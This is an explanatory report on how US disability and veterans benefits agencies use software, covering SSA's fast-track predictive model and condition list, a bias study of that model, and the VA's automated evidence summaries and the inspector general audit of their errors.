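# Automation in Disability and Veterans Benefits Decisions: Uses, Errors and Oversight

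## How disability claims are decided and where software enters

Disability benefits are regular government payments to people whose health limits their work and to veterans injured or made ill by military service. After a person files a claim, agency staff collect medical and other records, decide whether the person qualifies, work out the payment and send a letter with the result. Agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, France and the United Kingdom have used software for parts of this work, from sorting incoming claims to choosing which cases to reassess.

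The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the Social Security Administration (SSA) run the two largest American disability benefits systems. The VA compensates veterans for harm from their service, and the SSA pays people who are too ill or injured to work. Their legal tests differ, so a person can qualify under one but not the other.

The VA processed 3.11 million compensation claims in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, according to its *Putting Veterans First*. That was up from 3,001,734 the year before, as AM 1180 Radio reported in *VA Processes Record Number Of Veterans Disability Claims In 2026*. SSA receives about 2.2 million disability claims a year, according to *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025), a report from the National Academy of Social Insurance, a nonprofit body of experts. The VA's total counts claims it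 has finished, while SSA's counts claims as they arrive. One veteran may file several claims over a lifetime, for new conditions or for an old one that has worsened. At SSA, 911,000 initial claims were still waiting at the end of fiscal 2026, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026).

### A veteran's claim

A veteran can hold a full-time job and still receive VA compensation. The law requires service connection, the VA's finding that military service caused or worsened a disability. The veteran normally needs evidence of a current condition, of an injury, illness or exposure during service, and of a medical link between the two, though the law presumes the link for some conditions. Once the VA accepts service connection, it assigns a rating from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of 10, which sets the monthly payment. The VA generally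 pays nothing for a condition rated 0, even though it accepts the connection.

VA staff start by gathering evidence. They request service treatment records, personnel files, notes from private doctors and sometimes the veteran's Social Security file, and they may order a medical examination. VA describes this as usually the longest step in its guide for applicants. A document that arrives during a later stage sends the claim back to evidence gathering. In its April 2026 testimony, *Faster Decisions, Stronger Outcomes*, the Veterans of Foreign Wars (VFW), a veterans' organisation, attributed delays almost entirely to gathering evidence and arranging examinations, and noted that the steps VA controls directly are mostly automated or take days.

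A rating specialist then decides each condition and writes a rating decision, which consists of a narrative with the reasons and a code sheet with the veteran's past and present entitlements. Next, another claims processor skims the rating decision for obvious errors, enters the data that produce the payment and drafts the decision notice, according to *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands of Decisions* (2025), a report by the department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG). Staff call this step an award even when the decision is a denial.

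A senior claims processor then authorizes the decision after checking, among other things, that the right party signed the application, the claim date is correct and the decision covers every benefit the veteran asked for. This usually means opening several documents in the electronic file and typically takes about 21 minutes. Authorization releases the notice and any money, and the claim generally closes.

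The notice gives a successful veteran the rating, the monthly amount and the date payments start. A veteran who disagrees can file a supplemental claim with new evidence or request a higher-level review, in which a more senior reviewer looks again at the same file. The veteran can also appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, where a judge decides.

### A Social Security claim

Social Security pays disability benefits through two programmes. Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) covers people who have worked long enough and paid payroll taxes. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) goes to disabled or older people with very low incomes and few assets, whatever their work history. For fiscal 2026, SSA's *FY27 Budget Summary Table and Other Key Tables* estimates that 8.2 million people receive SSDI, with disabled workers averaging $1,623 a month, and that about 6.2 million blind or disabled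 people receive SSI, averaging $796 a month.

Both SSA programmes use the same medical test for adults. SSA finds a claimant either disabled or not disabled, with no equivalent of VA's partial ratings, such as 30 percent.

The claim starts with one of SSA's field offices, whose staff check the non-medical conditions such as age, employment and Social Security coverage. They send the case to a state agency, usually called a Disability Determination Service, which the federal government funds in full, as SSA's *Disability Determination Process* explains. There a disability examiner gathers medical evidence, first from the claimant's own doctors, and arranges a further examination if the records fall short. The examiner then works through five questions in order and stops as soon as one of them settles the claim:

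1. Is the person working and earning more than a set monthly limit? If so, the claim fails.
2. Is the condition severe, and has it lasted (or will it probably last) at least a year or end in death? If not, the claim fails.
3. Does the condition match an entry in SSA's list of disabling impairments, or equal one in severity? If so, the claim succeeds.
4. Can the person still do work they did in the past? If so, the claim fails.
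5. Can the person adjust to other work, given their age, education and experience? If so, the claim fails. Otherwise it succeeds.

Between the third and fourth questions, the examiner records what the person can still do despite the condition, such as how long they can stand, how much they can lift, and whether they can follow instructions. The last two questions depend on this assessment, and two careful examiners can disagree about it.

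The case then goes back to the field office, which calculates the benefit and starts paying it or, after a denial, keeps the file in case of an appeal. State agencies used about 13,000 work-years of staff time in fiscal 2025, including managers and clerks, or roughly one for every 170 new claims. They also handle first appeals. SSA plans to move the periodic medical rechecks of people already on benefits from state agencies to a federal site starting in fiscal 2027, according to its *FY27 President's Budget Overview*.

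A claimant who loses can ask for reconsideration, in which an examiner and medical team who had no part in the first decision review the claim afresh, along with any new evidence. The next step is a hearing before an administrative law judge, who handles only Social Security cases. The claimant has 60 days to request it, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a public finance think tank. The judge hears the claimant, and often medical and job experts, and makes a new decision. A claimant who loses there can ask SSA's Appeals Council to review the decision, and can then go to federal court.

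### What the software does

These agencies use three kinds of programs. The first, a rules engine, applies fixed if-then rules that people wrote, so the same input always gives the same result. In payment calculation, for example, a clerk enters a 50 percent rating and a spouse, and the program returns the monthly amount from the rate table. SSA still pays benefits with programs in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960. SSA's *FY27 Limitation on Administrative Expenses*, part of its budget request, argues that one reason to use COBOL is that it handles sums of money without rounding errors. A mistake in a rule has the same effect on everyone who meets the rule's conditions, which at least makes it possible to trace.

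A predictive model is a statistical model trained on past claims to estimate how likely some outcome is for a new one. SSA's Quick Disability Determination process uses such a model to select applications for accelerated review. Someone at the agency has to choose the score above which a claim gets different treatment, and because the score is only a likelihood, some claims above that cut-off will turn out not to belong there.

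Older language software searches records for items such as a diagnosis or a test result and marks where they occur, while newer versions also write text. SSA's IMAGEN (Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation) organises the medical evidence in a claimant's file, and SSA is extending it to summarise a case, with links to the underlying records. Either kind of software can miss something in a file of 1,000 pages, but software that writes can also make statements the file does not support, which is why the links matter.

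The job an agency gives its software matters more to a claimant than the kind of software it is. Some software orders the queue, so a claim with a low score waits longer but should, in principle, get the same decision. Other software gives information to the person who decides the claim. The VA's summary sheets, for example, list the evidence that software found in a veteran's file. Government Executive (2025) reported that a VA spokesman credited these sheets with part of the agency's recent gains in speed. Software can also make the decision itself, with nobody looking at the claim before the agency sends the letter.

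The table places some of the tools by agency, step and job.

| Tool | Agency | Step | Job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags on eligible files at intake | VA | Start of evidence gathering | Orders the queue |
| Quick Disability Determination model | SSA | Start of the state examiner's work | Orders the queue |
| Summary sheet | VA | Evidence review and rating | Informs a person |
| Pre-filled toxic exposure memo | VA | Evidence gathering | Informs a person |
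| IMAGEN | SSA | State examiner's evidence review | Informs a person |
| Vocational Analysis and Assessment Tool, which matches people to jobs | SSA | Questions four and five | Informs a person |
| Insight, which checks draft decisions for weaknesses | SSA | Judge's hearing and Appeals Council | Informs a person |
| Payment programs | SSA | After approval | Decides the amount |

GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* covers the intake flags along with other VA tools. For exposure memos, software fills in answers from the veteran's records and a claims processor completes the form. *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems* (Oliverio, 2026) gives the VA's own tally of 54,581 working hours saved across more than 181,000 forms, or about 18 minutes a form.

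In practice the jobs overlap. A claims processor who accepts every summary sheet without opening the file has in effect let the software decide. An agency could also use a queue-sorting model to grant claims, without changing the model, by approving every claim above a certain score.

### Ways a decision can be wrong

In a wrongful denial, the agency refuses benefits to someone who qualifies. In a wrongful grant, it pays someone who does not, and a later recheck may end the payments or lead the agency to demand the money back. An agency can also be right to pay but get the amount wrong, for example because the rating is too low or the file omits a spouse. An error in the date when entitlement begins affects back pay. At the average SSDI payment, a date six months too late costs a disabled worker about $9,700. A notice can also be defective, leaving out the evidence considered, the reasons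 or the appeal rights, so that the claimant has no good way to tell whether the decision was right.

The VA Office of Inspector General (OIG) sorts errors into three groups by consequence: those that led to a wrong payment, those that could affect a veteran's benefits but have not caused a wrong payment, and procedural errors that affect only the VA's own data. Error rates that include procedural errors are not directly comparable with rates that exclude them.

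Wrongful denial costs the claimant most, because it withholds the whole benefit rather than part of it. The average SSDI payment is about $19,500 a year. The claimant cannot easily replace that with wages, because earning above the limit in the first of SSA's five questions disqualifies them. Even reconsideration, a relatively quick way to correct a denial, took 241 days on average as of August 2025, according to SSA figures cited by AARP, an American organisation for older people.

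When an agency wrongly denies a claim because nobody requested the record that proves it, the agency is less likely to discover the error on its own than any other kind. Auditors can sample payments and match them against other records to find overpayments, but a denied claimant drops out of the payment system. Agencies can sample denials too, but quality reviewers mostly work from the same file as the first decision-maker, and without the missing record that file looks like that of a sound denial. The VA's review checklist includes a question on whether staff requested all pertinent records, which helps if something in the file points to the missing one. Otherwise only the claimant knows about it, and the agency finds out if the claimant appeals.

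Most do not, or not very far. The VA approves more than 60 percent of claims, AM 1180 Radio reported, which leaves as many as 1.2 million unsuccessful ones a year. About 3 percent of its decisions go to the Board, or some 93,000 if each claim counts as one decision. (Supplemental claims and higher-level reviews catch others.)

Social Security approves 16 percent of claims at reconsideration, according to figures cited by AARP. In older data from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, between 45 and 62 percent of people who asked for a hearing won there. These percentages do not measure how many denials were wrong, because people bring new evidence, their conditions worsen while they wait, and those who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who give up. The National Academy of Social Insurance also notes that individual judges' approval rates ranged from 10 to 90 percent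 for many years, though SSA has since narrowed the spread.

The accuracy of claims decisions can be measured per answer or per claim, and the two rates can differ widely. Veterans often claim several conditions at once, and for each the VA has to decide service connection, the disability percentage and the start date, so four conditions can mean twelve answers. If staff get each answer right 98 percent of the time and mistakes fall at random, only about 78 percent of twelve-answer claims will be free of errors (0.98 to the twelfth power). In practice, mistakes tend to cluster because one missing record can affect several answers, which makes the share of error-free claims somewhat higher. An accuracy figure such as the 94 percent that the VA reports is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to answers or to whole claims.

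## Sorting claims into fast and slow tracks

A single biopsy report can settle some disability claims, while others take months of record requests and examinations. If state examiners took claims in order of arrival, a person with weeks to live would wait behind people whose files take far longer to assess. SSA uses two kinds of software to move some claims ahead. Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) uses a predictive model, and Compassionate Allowances (CAL) searches the application for conditions on a list.

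### From the application form to the examiner

SSA tried Quick Disability Determination (QDD) in its Boston region in 2006 and had extended it nationwide by February 2008, according to the SSA research note *Quick Disability Determination Cases* (Koudou and Dely, 2022). Under the regulation, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Quick disability determination process* (2025), SSA must see a high probability that the person is disabled and must expect to verify the person's account easily and quickly. Because of the second condition, QDD does not rank people by how ill they are, and someone gravely ill whose records are scattered across many clinics may be a poor candidate.

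The model scores each new case, and the score determines whether the case gets a fast-track flag. According to SSA's inventory of its AI uses, the scores are based on application forms from millions of past applicants. The software runs when a field office sends the electronic case to the state agency, before an examiner has gathered any medical records, so it uses only the application form. It does not score cases that exist only on paper.

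The score therefore depends heavily on how the form is filled in. In *Processing Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Cases* (2024), SSA asks field office staff to record conditions in the claimant's own words and to be careful with abbreviations. It calls complete information about impairments, medical sources, tests and medications critical to identifying the right cases. Two people with the same cancer could get different scores if one lists the oncologist, the scan and the drugs while the other writes "cancer" and names a family doctor. Staff see an alert when the software flags a case, but SSA tells them not to mention it unless the claimant asks.

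A flagged case goes to an experienced examiner within one working day of reaching the state agency, while other cases may wait until someone is free. The examiner applies the same legal test to both and can still deny a flagged claim. Under SSA's *Making the Determination in Compassionate Allowances (CAL) or Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)* (2018), the examiner stops collecting evidence once it supports a fully favourable decision and passes the file to a medical or psychological consultant, who must give it priority. SSA once let examiners approve adult fast-track claims without a consultant, as Disabled World reported at the time, but its current instructions include sending the file to one.

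### Where the cut-off falls

SSA sets a target for the share of cases it flags, which in effect determines the cut-off score. Koudou and Dely give the target as 3.8 percent for fiscal 2009. SSA raised it in stages as it found it could handle more fast cases without losing accuracy, and settled on 6.5 percent from fiscal 2015.

In a hypothetical example, a state agency receives 10,000 claims a month, of which 800 are urgent, meaning that the claimant is severely ill and the proof is easy to get. The model scores each claim out of 100. Most of the urgent claims score high, but some score low because their forms contain little detail, and some ordinary claims also score high.

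Suppose also that the average wait is 90 days, every claim takes the same amount of examiner time, and flagged claims wait 10 days. Changing the order of the queue doesn't change the average wait, so the 80 days saved on each flagged claim are added to the combined wait for the other claims.

| Cut-off score | Claims flagged | Urgent claims caught | Urgent claims missed | Other claims let in | Wait on the slow track |
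| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 400 | 360 | 440 | 40 | 93 days |
| 80 | 700 | 560 | 240 | 140 | 96 days |
| 70 | 1,200 | 680 | 120 | 520 | 101 days |

Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 80 catches 200 more urgent claims and lets in 100 non-urgent ones. Lowering it again to 70 catches only 120 more urgent claims and lets in 380 non-urgent ones, because most of the urgent claims are already on the fast track. Each change lengthens the wait for everyone on the slow track, including the urgent claimants the model still misses, who now wait 101 days instead of 93.

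The average wait across all 800 urgent claims still falls, from 56 days to 36 and then to 24. These figures are based on the fast track staying as fast with three times as many cases. If the extra load raised the fast-track wait from 10 days to 30, the average urgent claimant would wait 40 days at a cut-off of 70, longer than the 36 days at a cut-off of 80.

Sorting probably delays slow-track claims less than the table shows. Quick cases take less examiner time, and clearing them first lowers the average wait. Much of the delay also comes from doctors and hospitals that are slow to send records, and reordering the queue doesn't affect those claims.

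### A list of conditions instead of a score

SSA started CAL in October 2008 with 25 rare diseases and 25 cancers. The list had 225 conditions by April 2017, and SSA has kept adding to it, most recently 14 conditions in August 2026, as Newsroom America reported. The software checks only the impairments the claimant lists. If one matches a condition on the CAL list by name, synonym or abbreviation, the software flags the claim, according to SSA's *Compassionate Allowances (CAL) and Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Fast-Track Processes* (2023). An examiner may then need very little evidence to confirm the diagnosis.

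Designated staff can add a CAL flag by hand, including at reconsideration or a hearing. Only the model can assign a QDD flag, which it does once, at the start of the initial claim. Staff can only remove that flag or restore it.

Because CAL is a fixed list, its software can miss a listed condition that a claimant misspells or words differently. For *SSA's Compassionate Allowance Initiative* (2017), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit arm, reviewed 74 claim files and interviewed staff at six state offices. One claimant with a soft-tissue cancer wrote "leiomysarcoma" instead of "leiomyosarcoma", and the software missed the claim, so staff had to add the flag. The software also missed "Lung Cancer terminal". The National Institutes of Health, which was helping SSA improve the software, had found more than 170 misspellings of "adenocarcinoma". SSA's inspector general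 had earlier checked 500 approved claims that had no flag but had a diagnosis code common among CAL claims. In 60 percent of them, the claimant appeared to describe a listed condition but had misspelled it or given too little detail.

It also flagged claims that it should not have. Staff at five of the six offices had seen flags on claims that mentioned only a family history of a listed condition, and an official at one office had seen pancreatitis flagged as pancreatic cancer. At four offices, staff believed that claimants or their representatives had planted key words to get a flag. That risk may explain why SSA does not release the data behind the predictive model. The reason given in the government's data catalogue, under *Predictive Model For Quick Decision (PMD)*, is that the data could give an unfair advantage to anyone who obtained them. A public list is easier to game than a secret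 score, but it is also easier to check, and GAO could trace each of these errors to a word on a form.

Examiners are supposed to catch what the software misses, but GAO found they did so unevenly. In fiscal 2016, 64 of 103 state offices added a CAL flag by hand once or not at all, while five offices made more than half of the additions. One examiner told GAO she delayed removing incorrect flags so claimants would get faster service.

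After SSA stopped holding public hearings in 2011 on conditions to add to the list, it relied partly on patient groups to suggest them, so the list was more likely to miss rare diseases with no organised advocates. SSA agreed with GAO's recommendations, which included searching systematically for new conditions and giving clearer guidance on correcting flags.

### How many claims, and how much faster

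According to Koudou and Dely, the predictive model flagged 6.3 percent of cases in fiscal 2015, 7.4 percent in 2019 and 7.1 percent (148,102 cases) in 2020. In 2020 it flagged 11.6 percent of children's cases and 6.3 percent of adults'. SSA fast-tracked 181,686 cases in fiscal 2015, or 6.9 percent, through the model and the CAL list combined, according to *Thousands More Social Security Disability Applications Go Faster With Quick Processing* (2016) by Allsup, a company that represents claimants. The model had flagged about 165,000 of these, so the list alone added only about 17,000. Many claims qualify by both routes, and CAL claims made up 2 to 5 percent of the caseload at most state offices.

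In fiscal 2020, state agencies took a median of 13 days to decide Quick Disability Determination (QDD) cases and 100 days to decide unflagged cases. They decided 45.5 percent of QDD cases within ten days, compared with 1.2 percent of unflagged cases. Roughly a quarter of QDD cases took more than a month, which raised the QDD average to 27 days. GAO cited SSA data showing that Compassionate Allowances (CAL) claims took about 2 weeks, compared with 12 weeks for all claims.

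Priority treatment does not explain the whole gap. The model picks cases partly because they look quick, and many would have finished early anyway. A fairer test would compare cases that scored just above the cut-off with cases just below it, since the two groups are alike in almost everything except the priority they received.

Allowance rates are much harder to find. SSA's yearly data, described in *Fast Track Process Public Use Files*, give each state's total and fast-tracked cases but not approvals. Koudou and Dely report waiting times and deaths but not approval rates. For CAL, SSA officials told GAO that they look for conditions where about 92 percent of claimants succeed, although an internal document also allowed for conditions with rates between 85 and 95 percent.

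SSA instructs examiners to remove the fast-track flag from a case if they deny every claim in it. An approval rate calculated only from cases that still had the flag at the end would therefore be close to 100 percent, however well or badly the model performed. To be useful, a published figure would have to count every case the software flagged at the start.

Koudou and Dely offer good evidence that the model finds very sick people. Among adults who applied in fiscal 2015 and eventually won benefits, 32.1 percent of those with a QDD flag died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5 percent of those without one. By 2022, SSA had recorded no death for 39.1 percent of the flagged group and 83.2 percent of the unflagged group. These figures show much more about the people the model flagged than about those it should have flagged but did not.

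### The 2023 bias study

SSA hired the research firm Abt Associates to study whether QDD treated applicants differently by race, ethnicity, sex, age or medical condition, and the firm finished in fiscal 2023. According to SSA's summary, *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Bias Investigation Project*, the first phase examined whether the process flagged some groups more often than others, and the second looked for possible explanations. Abt found differences between groups, but the summary doesn't include figures for them.

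If the model flagged different shares of Black and White applicants, that alone would be weak evidence of bias, because the groups might differ in how many have strong, easily proved claims. A better test would compare only the claims that SSA went on to allow quickly. These turned out to be the kind QDD is meant to find, so a fair model should flag similar shares for each race.

That comparison would also have weaknesses. A flag speeds up a claim, which makes the claim more likely to count as quickly allowed. Some strong claims that were never flagged would be left out because they took too long. This could make a racial gap look larger or smaller than it is.

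Any gap would also need explaining. If the model recognises some illnesses more reliably than others, and those illnesses are more common in one group, a difference between races will appear even if the model treats two people with the same illness alike. Differences between age groups can arise the same way. Abt had both SSA's programme data and outside data, but could not establish whether the differences it found reflected bias in the process.

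The model works from the form, and someone who sees a specialist regularly can list more tests and drugs than someone who relies on emergency rooms. A lower score for the second person might accurately reflect how hard the evidence will be to collect, or it might simply result from poor access to care. The selection gap alone can't show which explanation is right.

In its summary, SSA reports that Abt could not settle the question, but then that Abt concluded the process is not the source of the differences because it begins with a completed application. That conclusion does not follow, because SSA chose which parts of the form to feed into the model and how large a gap to accept, and a model can turn a small difference in how people describe their doctors into a large difference in whose claims go first. Even if the differences start outside the model, SSA may still be able to reduce them.

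The model may also have learned from claims that SSA wrongly denied. GAO, in *SSA Disability Decision-Making*, noted that SSA had historically approved a smaller share of African American applicants than of White ones. A Census Bureau paper, *Differences in Disability Insurance Allowance Rates* (2025), linked survey responses to SSA records for 2015 to 2019. Most gaps between racial groups shrank when the researchers compared applicants with similar health and economic circumstances, but some evidence of lower approval remained for Black men. If some of the remaining gap comes from wrong denials, a model trained on past decisions would tend to score similar claims too low, and a comparison limited to approved claims would not reveal the problem.

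Another useful check would be to compare how often SSA approves flagged claims in each group. If it approved 97 percent of flagged Black applicants and 90 percent of flagged White applicants, for instance, Black applicants would in effect need stronger claims to be flagged.

SSA's summary says only that Abt presented options for addressing the differences, without describing what the agency did next. The agency's current page on the process, *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*, describes continuing work to keep the model in line with recent applicants but mentions neither the study nor any resulting change. If SSA retrains the model on newer forms, the gap could be narrower or wider than the one Abt measured, and finding out would require repeating the study.

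### What a low score can still cost

A low QDD score leaves a claim in the ordinary queue but cannot deny it. This is probably the most important protection in the design, because if the model makes a mistake, the claimant waits longer but the examiner can still reach the right decision. By contrast, a high score from the models that pick beneficiaries for a medical recheck brings scrutiny.

Time matters a great deal to some of these people, though. At the current average SSDI payment, the 87-day difference between the two median waits in fiscal 2020 is worth about $4,600. Back pay may eventually cover much of that, but it does not help them pay rent while they wait.

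Many urgent cases remain on the slow track because it is so large. State agencies received nearly 2.1 million unflagged adult cases in fiscal 2015. Assuming, for scale, that SSA eventually approved a third of them, the 4.5 percent who died within a year would come to about 31,000 people. Even if SSA approved all of the roughly 125,000 flagged adult cases, deaths in the first year would come to about 40,000. Some of the 31,000 will have fallen ill or got worse after applying, and no model could have picked them out from the form. Others may have reached the front of the queue through CAL or a separate terminal illness flag that staff can set by hand.

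A claimant whom the model wrongly fails to flag can do little about it. Staff do not normally mention the score, and nobody in the field office or the state agency can add the flag later. The practical remedy is to get a terminal illness or CAL flag instead, which works for a person with a listed cancer but not for someone with a severe combination of ordinary conditions.

The flag might also affect the decision. An examiner with a QDD case knows that the model predicts an approval, and may look less hard for reasons to doubt it. Examiners could also take a missing flag as a sign of a weak claim, even though more than nine in ten cases have no flag and many of those succeed. SSA could test for this by hiding the flag from examiners on a random sample of cases, without changing their place in the queue, and comparing the approval rates.

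### Picking out and grouping cases for hearings

Waits are longer at the hearing stage, so sorting claims could help more there. SSA put the average wait at 265 days in fiscal 2025, the lowest in two decades, according to the *Washington Examiner* article *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) cites GAO's count of nearly 110,000 people who died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on appeal.

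Under SSA's *Assignment of Service Area Cases to Administrative Law Judges* (2026), a hearing office's chief judge assigns cases to judges in rotation, oldest request first, unless a special situation calls for a different order. QDD and CAL cases keep their priority if they reach the hearing stage. SSA's AI inventory also lists PATH, a model that screens for cases likely to succeed at a hearing and refers them to judges or senior adjudicators for early review.

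PATH works much like QDD, and a low score again puts the claimant further back in the queue. But its training data is less reliable because judges have differed widely in how often they approve claims, so whether a past case succeeded depended partly on who heard it. A model trained on those outcomes will have learned something about both the strength of cases and the habits of judges, and the two may be hard to separate.

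Other software groups similar cases together, regardless of their chances of success. An attorney who prepares several back-injury cases in a row can keep the relevant rules and the usual gaps in evidence in mind. For routine claim work, the inventory describes a comparable program, which reads the text of outstanding tasks and sorts them by topic so that technicians can review them faster.

Rotating cases among judges spreads each kind of case across the office, which limits the effect of any one judge's leanings and makes an unusually strict or generous judge easier to spot. If grouping sent most back-injury cases to one judge, a low approval rate could mean a strict judge or a weak set of claims, and claimants would have few similar cases from other judges to compare it with. Grouping only the preparation work and still assigning judges by rotation would save most of the same time while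 keeping the benefits of rotation.

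## Summarising medical evidence for VA claims processors

SSA's fast-track model works only from the application form, but a VA tool called Automated Decision Support also gathers a veteran's medical records and searches them for evidence about the claimed condition. It lists what it finds on a summary sheet for the rating specialist who will decide the claim. In some cases it also orders the medical examination.

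### From the mail to the summary sheet

*VBA Automation Helps Serve Veterans More Efficiently & Equitably* (Gatti, 2024) describes how the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), the part of the VA that handles claims, processes new claims. Whether a claim arrives by post or through the VA's website, software extracts the text from the page images, matches the claimant to a VA profile and opens the right type of claim. It also adds markers, for example to give priority to veterans in high-risk circumstances.

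The software then identifies which condition the veteran is claiming. People describe the same illness in many ways, and some write by hand, so the VA trained the software on varied wording, both typed and handwritten. A mistake at this step would affect the later ones, because the software would search for evidence of the wrong condition.

A claim continues through the automated process only if it passes a series of checks:

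- The VA has not already denied the veteran's claim for the same condition.
- The veteran's discharge was not dishonourable.
- The electronic file contains the veteran's service treatment records.
- The veteran's profile does not carry a high-sensitivity marker.
- The claim includes nothing that the VA sends to specialist staff, such as military sexual trauma or the fatal nerve disease ALS.
- The wording suits automated processing. The word "tort", for instance, rules a claim out.
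- The veteran wants a higher rating for a condition the VA already accepts. Otherwise, the VA must have switched on automation for conditions that the law presumes to be service-connected, and the file must show service in a place covered by the PACT Act, a 2022 law that widened benefits for toxic exposure.

If a claim fails any of these checks, a claims processor gathers the evidence by hand. The automated claims are therefore simpler than average, so directly comparing their accuracy with that of other claims would make the software look better than it is.

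For the remaining claims, the software pulls records from VA medical centres and searches them, along with the documents already in the veteran's file, for diagnoses, symptoms and treatments that matter under the rating rules. For high blood pressure, these are mainly blood pressure readings and medications. The software puts the results on the summary sheet, arranged by relevance and date.

The software then compares what it has found with the rating rules for the condition. If it finds relevant evidence from the right period, it marks the claim ready for decision and sends it to a rating specialist. If not, it orders an examination, provided it has reviewed every condition in the claim. If the claim includes a condition it cannot review, it drafts a request and leaves staff to place the order.

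Claims processors used to judge whether the evidence was sufficient. If the software wrongly marks a claim as ready, the veteran may miss an examination that would have shown a worse condition. The rating specialist can still order one, but only if they notice it is needed.

The tool also checks some legal requirements, such as whether a Navy veteran served within 12 nautical miles of certain areas. Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, gave this example at an April 2026 hearing covered in Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). A screen shows staff which requirements the veteran has satisfied. A specialist can compare a list of blood pressure readings with the file fairly quickly, but to check a "satisfied" mark they have to repeat the search behind it, which makes the mark easier to accept on trust.

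### From one condition to more than 170

The VA began in December 2021 at its office in Boise, Idaho, with claims that asked only for a higher rating for high blood pressure. It chose this condition because the rating depends on objective measurements. The project had completed only 183 claims by the end of September 2022. By January 2023 the VA had added 56 diagnostic codes, the numbers it gives to medical conditions, and was using the tool at eight offices.

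In April 2024 Gatti put the total at 171 codes and more than 800 million pages of medical records. In May 2026 The War Horse, a news site that covers the military and veterans, reported just over 170 codes and described the tool as part of a $485 million contract with IBM. The number of codes had therefore changed little in two years, although the VA's press secretary told the news site Nextgov/FCW in March 2026 of plans to cover more conditions and types of claim, according to Government Executive.

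Many other conditions are harder to summarise than high blood pressure, which is recorded as a pair of numbers in a fairly standard form. Evidence about back pain or depression is more often a description of what someone can't do, spread over years of notes by different doctors. A summary sheet for one of these conditions can list every relevant visit and still give a poor idea of how disabled the veteran is.

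### The audit of the first 183 claims

VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined the high blood pressure project. The auditors randomly sampled 30 of the 97 claims completed between December 2021 and May 2022 and found faulty information on 11 of the summary sheets. After VA managers reported changes to the search software and encouraged further review, the auditors sampled 30 of the 86 claims completed from June to September 2022 and found faulty information on 17 of the sheets.

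In each sample, eight of the 30 decisions were wrong. That makes 16 out of 60, or 27 percent.

The report gives no margin of error. A standard calculation for random samples puts the true share of wrong decisions among the 183 claims at about 17 to 36 percent, or 32 to 66 claims. This range applies only to those claims and is weak evidence about error rates for other conditions, other offices or later versions of the software.

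The samples are also too small to show that the sheets got worse, because a difference of six sheets between two groups of 30 could easily arise by chance. But the second sample showed no sign of the improvement that managers had led the auditors to expect.

### Errors from the software

The software missed readings and medications, got some readings and dates wrong, and listed the same evidence more than once. One sheet included a blood pressure reading dated 1 January 1902 for a veteran born in 1959, and listed several oxygen levels as blood pressure readings. The sheets also gave no context. Blood pressure can rise during an emergency room visit, for example, but the rating should reflect the veteran's usual condition.

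A rating specialist can often spot a false entry, such as a reading dated 1902, but can't detect an omission from the sheet alone. In one case, a VA medical centre took three readings on the same day, but the sheet listed only two. One of those two was high enough for a higher rating, and the specialist, who appears to have used only the sheet, granted the increase. With the third reading included, only one of the three supported it. This error favoured the veteran, but omitting a high reading could lead a specialist to deny an increase.

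Some omissions were predictable because the software could not search every system that a rating specialist has to check, including the viewer that shows records from the Department of Defense and private doctors. The VA put a warning about this on each sheet, and pointed out to the auditors that the sheet ended with a list of documents the software could not review. Specialists still told the auditors there was a risk of deciding claims from the sheet alone.

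The warning limits how much time the sheet can save, because a specialist who follows it still reads the whole file. One who saves a lot of time has probably skipped something. The VA OIG concluded that the sheets did not reduce the work of reviewing the evidence. That may be a little harsh, since even an incomplete list can show a reader where to start. The OIG did accept that the project reduced manual work by letting claims bypass the processor who would normally gather the evidence.

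### Errors from the instructions

A rating for high blood pressure depends on the "predominant" reading, meaning the most common one. In December 2021 a manager in the VA's automation office emailed the Boise office that one reading could be enough if it fitted the other evidence and the veteran was not in distress at the time. The VA's claims manual requires three readings when a veteran is examined for this kind of claim.

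Rating specialists on the project told the auditors that they would decide a claim differently if it had come through the ordinary process. Two veterans with identical records could therefore get different results, depending on whether the software handled their claims.

In February 2022, at the automation office's request, the VA also changed its manual to let staff skip the examination when the existing evidence was "otherwise adequate for rating purposes". The VA did not define "adequate". One VA quality reviewer then marked a decision based on a single reading as an error, while another accepted a similar decision.

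In one of the sampled claims, the veteran's records contained only one reading from the previous year. The specialist refused a higher rating without ordering an examination, which the auditors judged premature. Even a perfect summary sheet would have shown only that reading, so better software alone could not have prevented the error.

VA officials disagreed about whether one reading was enough. In December 2022 the VA's lawyers, citing a court decision, advised that the law did not forbid relying on one reading and that the VA should change any documents implying otherwise. They did not consult a doctor because they had been asked a legal question. The VA office responsible for compensation policy then obtained a medical opinion that one reading was not enough, and in January 2023 the VA settled on three. Some of the 16 wrong decisions may therefore have been lawful but contrary to VA policy.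 However, the VA's national quality reviewers agreed that the eight errors in the first sample were errors.

The VA OIG attributed the wrong decisions mainly to unclear and inconsistent instructions, and its figures are consistent with that. The number of faulty sheets rose from 11 to 17 between the two samples, while the number of wrong decisions stayed at eight. With 28 faulty sheets and 16 wrong decisions in total, at least 12 faulty sheets accompanied a correct decision, either because the specialist caught the fault or because it did not matter. The OIG didn't report how many wrong decisions also had a faulty sheet, so it is unclear how much the software contributed to the errors.

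### Why the VA's own checks missed the problem

Several groups reviewed the project's work and reached very different results.

| Reviewer | What they checked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VA OIG, both samples | 60 sheets and decisions | 28 faulty sheets, 16 wrong decisions |
| VA regional quality staff, from June 2022 | Sheets for 167 of the 183 claims | 100 percent accurate |
| Contractor, by January 2023 | 37 sheets | Faults in all 37 |
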